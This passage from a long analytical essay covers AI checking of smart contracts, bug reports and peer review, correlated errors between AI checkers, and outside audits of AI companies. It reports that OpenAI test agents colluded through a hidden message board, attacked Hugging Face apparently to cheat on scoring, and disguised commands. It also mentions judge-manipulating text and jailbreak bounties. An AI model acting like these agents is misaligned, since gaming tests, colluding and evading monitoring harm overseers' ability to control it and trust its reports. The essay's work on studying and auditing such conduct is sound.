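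The results for exploitation changed most. The best agent in the re-evaluation scored 61.1% on EVMbench's tasks, but no agent succeeded in 110 attempts on the recent thefts. Those attempts had stricter rules, as agents got no hints and had to end with a profit. In June, newer models in Huang and colleagues' benchmark scored up to 43.7% on historical thefts when given the flaw's location. The failures in March therefore reflect the models and test conditions of the time more than any lasting limit.

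*Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the two mid-2026 scores, both from GPT-5.5. The researchers gave agents access to 83 sets of written instructions for auditors. GPT-5.5 consulted them in all 40 audits and found 97 flaws, up from 79 without access. Claude Opus 4.8 found 64 flaws with access and 62 without, but it never opened the instructions, so a difference that small means little.

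### How many of the findings are false?

Neither EVMbench nor the re-evaluation penalized false alarms, so an agent could improve its score by reporting everything that looked suspicious. Gao and colleagues did count false alarms. With the instructions, GPT-5.5 reported 293 findings, of which 97 matched a flaw in the answer key. If a person needed an hour to check each finding, they would spend about three hours for each listed flaw they confirmed.

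The other 196 findings were not all false, because an answer key contains only what earlier reviewers found. Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit* gives an idea of how much reviewers miss. Dedaub took eight of its old audits, hid the reports and had AI agents examine the same code. An agent's ten most severe findings per audit included, on average, 4.5 that were already in the human report and about 1.1 serious bugs that the auditors had missed.

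People had found 61 serious bugs in the eight audits. The agents together found 32 of these and 16 new ones. People therefore found 79% of the 77 known bugs and the agents found 62%, though these percentages exclude any bugs that both missed. The agents caught 17 of the 22 critical and high-severity bugs in the human reports but only 15 of the 39 medium ones. Mansouri writes that the missed medium ones tend to involve business logic, accounting or the protocol's own specification.

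Dedaub sells human audits, so it benefits from the conclusion that AI isn't enough. It also published 16 of its own misses, which makes the comparison more credible. The bigger problem is that the results go out of date quickly. In the six audits that used Solidity, the most common smart-contract language, the typical agent found 23% of the serious bugs in June and 45% in October.

### What a scan costs attackers and defenders

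In a 2025 simulation described by Anthropic, GPT-5 scanned 2,849 recently deployed contracts at a cost of $3,476, or about $1.22 each. It found two previously unknown flaws that would have been worth $3,694 to a thief. The profit would have been only $218, or about 8 cents per contract, but at half the price per scan it would have been nearly $2,000. Small reductions in cost can therefore make unprofitable large-scale scanning profitable.

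Defenders can scan code cheaply too. Mansouri reports that scanning 10,000 lines costs $13 to $22 with one prompt to a leading model, and about $756 with the most elaborate system. Even at the higher price, scanning 500 lines would cost less than $40, compared with around $50,000 for a small audit by a firm.

The price of a scan leaves out most of the defender's work, though. If a scan produces ten findings and an engineer on $50 an hour needs an hour to review each, the review costs $500. An attacker can skip this step, because simulating a theft shows whether it makes money. The attacker also needs only one flaw, while the defender needs to find them all. If a contract has five serious flaws and a scan has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it finds all five about a third of the time.

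Defenders also have to pay for repairs. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 cost $1.30 per case for finding a flaw and $2.31 for attempting a repair. Since 23.4% of the repairs succeeded, each successful repair cost about $10. This is still very cheap, provided the owner has tests good enough to show which repairs worked.

### Letting a machine reject reports

HackenProof claims to triage 70% of incoming bug reports automatically. If 150 of 1,000 reports are valid and the software correctly closes 700 of the others, people have to read only 300 reports, half of them valid. At two hours per report, the review time per valid report would fall from about 13 hours to four.

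The 70% measures how much work the machine does, but a buyer also needs to know how many valid reports it closes. Those errors are hard to see because nobody reads the closed reports. The platform could have people re-check a random sample, as the engineers did with pollution readings in Gujarat. But if they re-check 100 of the 700 closed reports and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 3%, or 21 valid reports. That is about one in eight of the valid reports received. To rule out such losses, the platform has to re-check far more than 100.

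The AI judge that graded EVMbench had a related but easier task, comparing agents' reports with the known flaws, and its error rate has been measured independently. Peng and colleagues tested three models as judges. All three accepted every one of 120 correct reports and wrongly accepted between 0.8% and 2.5% of incorrect ones. When incorrect reports began with text claiming that they matched the answer, the oldest model accepted 3.3% of them.

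A bounty platform has no answer key, so its error rates are probably higher. Its reports also come from people who want money and can keep rewording a report until the automated checker accepts it. Triage also requires judging whether a real problem is a vulnerability. Most of the reports that Anthropic's scanner made to curl described real problems, but the scanner was usually wrong to call them vulnerabilities.

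### Trials of AI in peer review

Research papers rarely have an answer key either, so conferences have mostly measured whether people found AI reviews helpful. In 2025 ICLR ran a randomised trial in which an AI gave feedback on more than 20,000 reviews. It pointed out vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and rude remarks, and reviewers could ignore it. About 27% of those who got feedback revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Researchers who compared the versions without knowing which was which found the revised ones more informative.

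ICLR chose at random which reviews would get feedback, so the feedback very probably caused the changes. It is less certain that it led to better checking. Goldberg and colleagues had found at NeurIPS that people prefer longer reviews even when the extra text adds no information, and a clear, polite review can still miss the mistake that ruins a paper.

AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting and gave each of the nearly 23,000 papers in full review an additional review, clearly labelled as written by AI. The system wrote them all in less than a day. People would have needed about 138,000 hours, at six hours per review. In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones for technical accuracy.

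That is an impressive result for a job that conferences struggle to staff. But every paper got an AI review, so there was no comparison group to show whether the reviews improved the conference's decisions. People's impressions of accuracy are also a weak substitute for a count of errors. A conference could get that count by planting known mistakes in a sample of papers, with the authors' consent, and recording how many each kind of reviewer finds.

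### When two checkers make the same mistakes

Running a second AI costs little, but having several models check the same work helps only if they miss different faults. Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of faults. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss exactly the same faults.

Most cases lie in between. If each checker misses a share *m* and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

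*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 10% and *r* at 0.5, the pair would miss 5.5% of faults. Out of 1,000 faults, that is 55, while someone who assumed independence would expect 10. This is one way AI checking AI could produce the false confidence that Catalini and colleagues warn about.

Language models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have agreed 33% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The models studied are now old, but the finding gives little reason to expect better models to make more varied mistakes.

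The agents that searched for flaws in smart contracts also made some of the same errors. All eight of Peng and colleagues' agents missed the same four of the 22 thefts. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of thefts missed by all eight would have been about 0.07. This comparison exaggerates the problem because half of the agents were the same OpenAI model at different settings. With only the best agent from each of the four companies, the expected number is about 1.3, still well below four.

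In Dedaub's October test, the typical agent found 45% of the serious Solidity bugs, and all the agents together found 73%. Five independent agents that each found 45% would together have found about 95%. Agents would tend to miss the same bugs even if their models had nothing in common, because some bugs are harder to find than others.

A study by the company Echo seems to point the other way. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that three models from different companies examined the same open-source software. Echo removed duplicates and false alarms from the models' 446 findings, which left 121 potential issues. Only one of these issues appeared in all three models' findings, while 20 appeared in two models' findings and 100 in only one model's.

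The small overlap is partly an argument for using several models, but it also suggests that many issues remain undiscovered. If each model had an independent one-in-six chance of finding any given issue, the overlap would be almost exactly like Echo's, and the three would have missed about 167 issues, more than the 121 they found. This estimate is rough because any false alarms left among the 121 would probably have been reported by only one model each, making the overlap look smaller.

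In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes a sensible way to work with such checkers. Idrissi asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with an argument, then reads it critically in person. The models' objections often save time, but an argument they all accept may still be wrong. A different kind of check, such as a proof, a test or a review by someone who knows the field, is likely to add more than another model.

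### Will checking stop being scarce?

The strongest reason to think checking can be automated is the speed of progress. Formal proofs that once took person-years now take days. In Dedaub's October test, one prompt to a leading model did better than the elaborate systems of four months earlier. If this continues, a few dollars may soon buy a better search for flaws than $50,000 buys from people today. More automated checkers can also be added within weeks, whereas new council auditors need years of training.

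Automating the checking speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a team spends ten hours on each report: six to confirm the flaw, one to decide how much it matters and three to repair it. If AI reduced the confirmation time to zero, four hours would remain, so the team could handle two and a half times as many reports. By comparison, reports to curl rose about twentyfold, from three or four a week in September 2025 to ten a day at their peak 13 months later.

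AI may also reduce the work of repairing flaws, but the evidence conflicts. Peng and colleagues cite an EVMbench result in which GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of flaws when told which mechanism was broken. The best agent in Huang and colleagues' benchmark repaired 23.4%, even though it was given the type of flaw, the function and the attack. Their benchmark is closer to a maintainer's task, because repairs had to work in contracts with real users and keep earlier transactions working.

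Deciding what the work should do will probably be the hardest part to automate, and how much of this people still have to do depends on how often they can reuse the answer. Experts wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis once, and it would serve for checking any proof. But a lending protocol's collateral rules apply only to that protocol. Somebody has to write them down, make sure they match what users were promised, and do both again whenever the rules change. Otherwise, even a perfect checker has nothing to compare the code with.

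## Outside auditors for AI companies

AI safety auditors mostly lack detailed standards like those financial auditors use to check company accounts. Six large AI companies have nevertheless agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026.

### What companies have promised and what the law requires

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is what the administration calls AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company sets up controls on its models, an internal team checks that they work, an external "auditor or evaluator" checks again, and independent directors receive the reports. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside a test environment.

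The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the new ones:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
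| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the audits. An auditor that starts early could help write the standards, but would later be checking its own work. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, and the accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding.

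The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor is to assess whether the controls work. Under the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the internal team and the auditor are to "monitor model safety", which sounds like a continuous and much larger job. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

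The Paris Call, another voluntary agreement, dates from 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Developers promise to support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already allows little outside testing could reasonably claim to comply. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the agreement is too weak.

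The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require an annual outside audit, but the European Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to use outside evaluators, with some exceptions. One exception covers a company that searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one, so the code's drafters evidently expected a shortage.

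Illinois has gone further than any other US state. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York require developers to publish safety information but not to have it audited (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* describes a single compulsory audit in New York, but the state removed its audit requirement during negotiations. In September, California created a registry of AI auditors and a framework for organisations that assess AI systems (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

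### Who the auditors are

Several kinds of organisation could do this work. The commercial firms Schellman and A-LIGN assess other companies' security and privacy controls, and are usually paid by the company they assess. Large accounting firms are also interested. EY's *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026) advises directors. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models at public expense.

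METR is a research nonprofit that relies mainly on donations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that METR takes no payment from companies for such assessments but accepts free use of their models. For that investigation, METR sent OpenAI two of its own staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

The number of people who could audit a leading AI company is hard to estimate. Total staff numbers at firms like Schellman or EY would be a poor guide, because most of their employees work on other things. A register of qualified individuals, like the one that showed England had only 99 partners able to sign council audits, would be more useful.

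Six companies may not need many auditors. If five specialists spent four months a year at each company, the work would take 120 person-months, or ten full-time people. If auditors also examined ten new models a year at each company, with three people spending two months on each model, they would need another 30 full-time people. The number of auditors needed therefore depends mostly on how often the companies choose or are required to be checked.

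An auditor with so few clients also has less to lose by hiding a problem. In the earlier example based on DeAngelo's argument, reporting a misstatement cost the auditor $100,000. If the six signatories were that auditor's only clients, the expected loss from hiding a problem at one of them would be just $25,000. A large accounting firm has thousands of other clients who might leave after a scandal, which is a reason to use such a firm even if METR's staff know more about AI.

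### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Mistakes in the test made some of the tasks impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another through a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

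METR's three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but worked there for six, between 29 July and 16 August. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts (records of what individual agents did and thought), which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that this collection was incomplete, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts for a third visit, including some from the first set.

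| | What METR had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Some messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
| Transcripts | About 1,300, including the agents' reasoning | Just under a tenth of the agents' activity on the board |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents | The internal model that made up the other 95% |
| People | Detailed conversations with nine researchers | |
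| OpenAI's systems | Data that OpenAI supplied on request | Direct access |

Nobody could have read all this in six days. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Even one million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than 30 years to read full time. METR therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, using about $400,000 worth of free computing, or roughly $22,000 per investigator for each day on site.

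The AI analysts made the work possible but were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that it was misleading the investigators. Using a different company's model would have reduced this risk, though models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

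The evidence could also have been false. At BF Borgers the auditor's own staff forged the audit files, but here the systems under investigation were trying to forge the evidence. Over 7% of the transcripts contained commands that an agent had disguised as something else. The examples METR found were small and obvious, but a successful forgery might leave no trace. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator rights over a system that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages in any important way, but could not rule it out.

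METR established with reasonable confidence how the agents cooperated and why they attacked. But the agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. An auditor under the White House accord would have to assess safeguards. METR's work is therefore a good example of how to investigate an incident, but it covers only part of what a full audit would require.

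### A standard to audit against

NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that an Illinois audit will test whether a company follows the safety plan it wrote. Suppose one developer promises to test its safeguards every week and does so in 45 weeks out of 52, while another promises one test a year and does it. The first would fail the audit and the second would pass, even though the first tested 45 times as often, which would give companies a reason to promise less.

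The Paris Call's signatories plan to develop common technical standards and evaluation methods. This would make audits easier to compare, but the standards could require the wrong things. An accountant can check whether a company followed the rules for recording revenue, but nobody has a similarly reliable way to estimate from a set of tests how likely a model is to cause a disaster. If regulators fix a standard too early, companies may work on passing tests that are poor measures of the danger.

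Audits against a company's own plan can still be worthwhile in the meantime. They can show whether the company did what it told the public it would do, but not whether the plan was good enough.

### Who chooses and pays

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* recommends that AI auditors work like accounting firms. Under that model, a company would normally choose and pay its auditor, and both the accord and the Illinois law appear to leave the choice to the company.

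In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, Schellman's chief executive, proposes rules to protect auditors' independence under this arrangement. Auditors would have to disclose business relationships with the client before they start and explain how they manage conflicts. They would also have to meet minimum qualifications and have their work independently reviewed. *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary by an auditor at A-LIGN, adds that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both firms could gain business from such rules, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

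Disclosure still leaves the auditor dependent on the client. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The Illinois law requires large developers to help pay for running its system, and a state could use a similar fund to assign and pay auditors. I expect companies would object on security grounds, since they would have to show their most valuable secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen, which might also work for a competitor. There is also a risk, as the English councils' experience shows, that a public body would set the fee too low.

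Refusing payment doesn't fully solve the problem either. METR writes that it depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. This worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. An auditor that needs a company's permission to return can feel the same pressure as one that needs its money. A legal right of access would help in both cases.

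### Re-checking the auditors

A second team could repeat a random sample of an auditor's tests. Suppose an auditor reports 50 tests but invented five of them. If the second team repeats ten at random, it has a 69% chance of choosing at least one of the five. Desai's proposal for independent quality review could include checks like this, though it doesn't specify them.

The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, and the company AIUC offer a program that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai supports the program and its use of an established type of audit of a company's security controls. But retesting the product doesn't check the auditor. If the same people run the same weak test four times a year, they will probably miss the same problem each time.

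Repeating a test on an AI system also requires the system to still be available. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so METR couldn't question it. That may have been sensible for security, but it prevented outsiders from running their own experiments. To allow repeat tests, companies would need to preserve a restricted copy of the model and the test conditions.

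### Liability and insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines standards and audits with insurance for AI agents. An insurer that has to pay when an agent causes harm has a reason to find out how safe the agent is. It can also charge careful companies less, which rewards them for checking their agents even if no regulator requires it.

This should work best for common and limited losses, such as a customer-service agent giving wrong refunds, because insurers can learn from many similar claims. The Illinois law covers catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control, and these have hardly any claims history. The losses might also be far too large to insure. If an accident did $5 billion of damage and the policy's limit were $50 million, the insurer would bear only 1% of the damage and have little reason to pay for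 checks that prevent the rest.

Making auditors liable has a similar limit. An auditor who earns $1 million from a client can't cover a billion-dollar loss and may refuse to give any opinion. Penalties for invented tests or undisclosed conflicts of interest seem more practical, because an honest auditor can avoid them. The Paris Call's governments recognise that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but the agreement doesn't settle the question.

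### Publishing the findings

The Paris Call's signatories have agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public collection. Desai wants reports to describe their scope, limits and important findings. Readers could then see whether an auditor had examined the company's main safeguards or only a small part of them.

Some results need to stay private, such as instructions for getting around a safeguard. But the company being checked has an interest in deciding what counts as sensitive. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. METR could state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to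 its conclusions. Other auditors could copy this useful protection, but only if their contracts let them include such a statement.

Compulsory publication could make companies less willing to show outsiders anything they don't have to. This objection is serious while access is voluntary, but it would be much weaker if the law required the audit and gave the auditor a right to the evidence.

### Paying for individual findings

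In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a way of asking questions that gets past a model's safeguards on a range of dangerous subjects. In OpenAI's version, a single prompt had to get the model to answer ten set questions about biology. A clear test like this makes submissions easier to triage, because the company can run the prompt and see whether it works. Paying for findings also brings in people the company would never have thought to hire.

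But outsiders can only look for problems they can reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and most were copies of a model the public couldn't access, so no bounty hunter could have found the message board. An absence of bounty claims also doesn't show that a model is safe, since participants may have searched elsewhere. Bounties are therefore at best a useful addition to an audit.

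### Where new auditors will come from

Desai recommends combining technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, with assurance professionals, who know how to test controls and evidence. This is probably the quickest way to increase capacity because neither group has to learn everything the other knows. The accountants' offering with AIUC takes the same approach.

The technical half may be harder to find, since the people who understand the newest models best often work for the companies that build them. As auditors, they would bring that knowledge, but they would also have former colleagues at those companies and might own shares in them. Banning them from auditing for several years would protect independence but worsen the shortage. California's registry will help companies find auditors but won't train new ones.

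Illinois has allowed almost 18 months between signing its law and the start of compulsory audits, which could be enough to train accountants for parts of the work. The accord allowed three months, so its first auditors will have to be people who already do similar work, and they may have to limit the audits to what they know how to check.

### Annual audits and daily checks

An annual audit tests whether a company's controls work, while daily checking covers particular outputs, such as a change to a program or a legal draft. The number of audits depends on the number of companies, but the number of daily checks can rise with the amount their AI produces.

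Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 code changes a day. If each takes half an hour to check, the company needs more than 60 full-time reviewers. An auditor could instead pick 200 of the year's changes at random and check them in 100 hours. If ten had a fault that the company's checks had missed, the auditor would estimate that 5% of the year's changes had such faults, with a plausible range of about 3% to 9%. The audit would measure how well the daily checks work without repeating all of them, but the company could use it to fix only the ten faults it found.

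The lessons from curl and the bug bounties apply best to the daily work. A company with thousands of outputs needs to reduce the effort each check takes, for example with working demonstrations, automated tests and proofs. It also needs people to fix the problems that the checks find. The lessons from Gujarat and the accounting regulator apply best to the annual audit, where independence matters more than speed. Random re-checks are useful for both.

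An annual visit is also too slow to stop an incident. The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on the 19th. An auditor visiting for two weeks at a random time of year would have had about a 4% chance of being there during those three days. But the auditor could test the company's alarms by staging harmless incidents without warning. Alarms that missed a fifth of such incidents would have only about a 1% chance of detecting 20 in a row.
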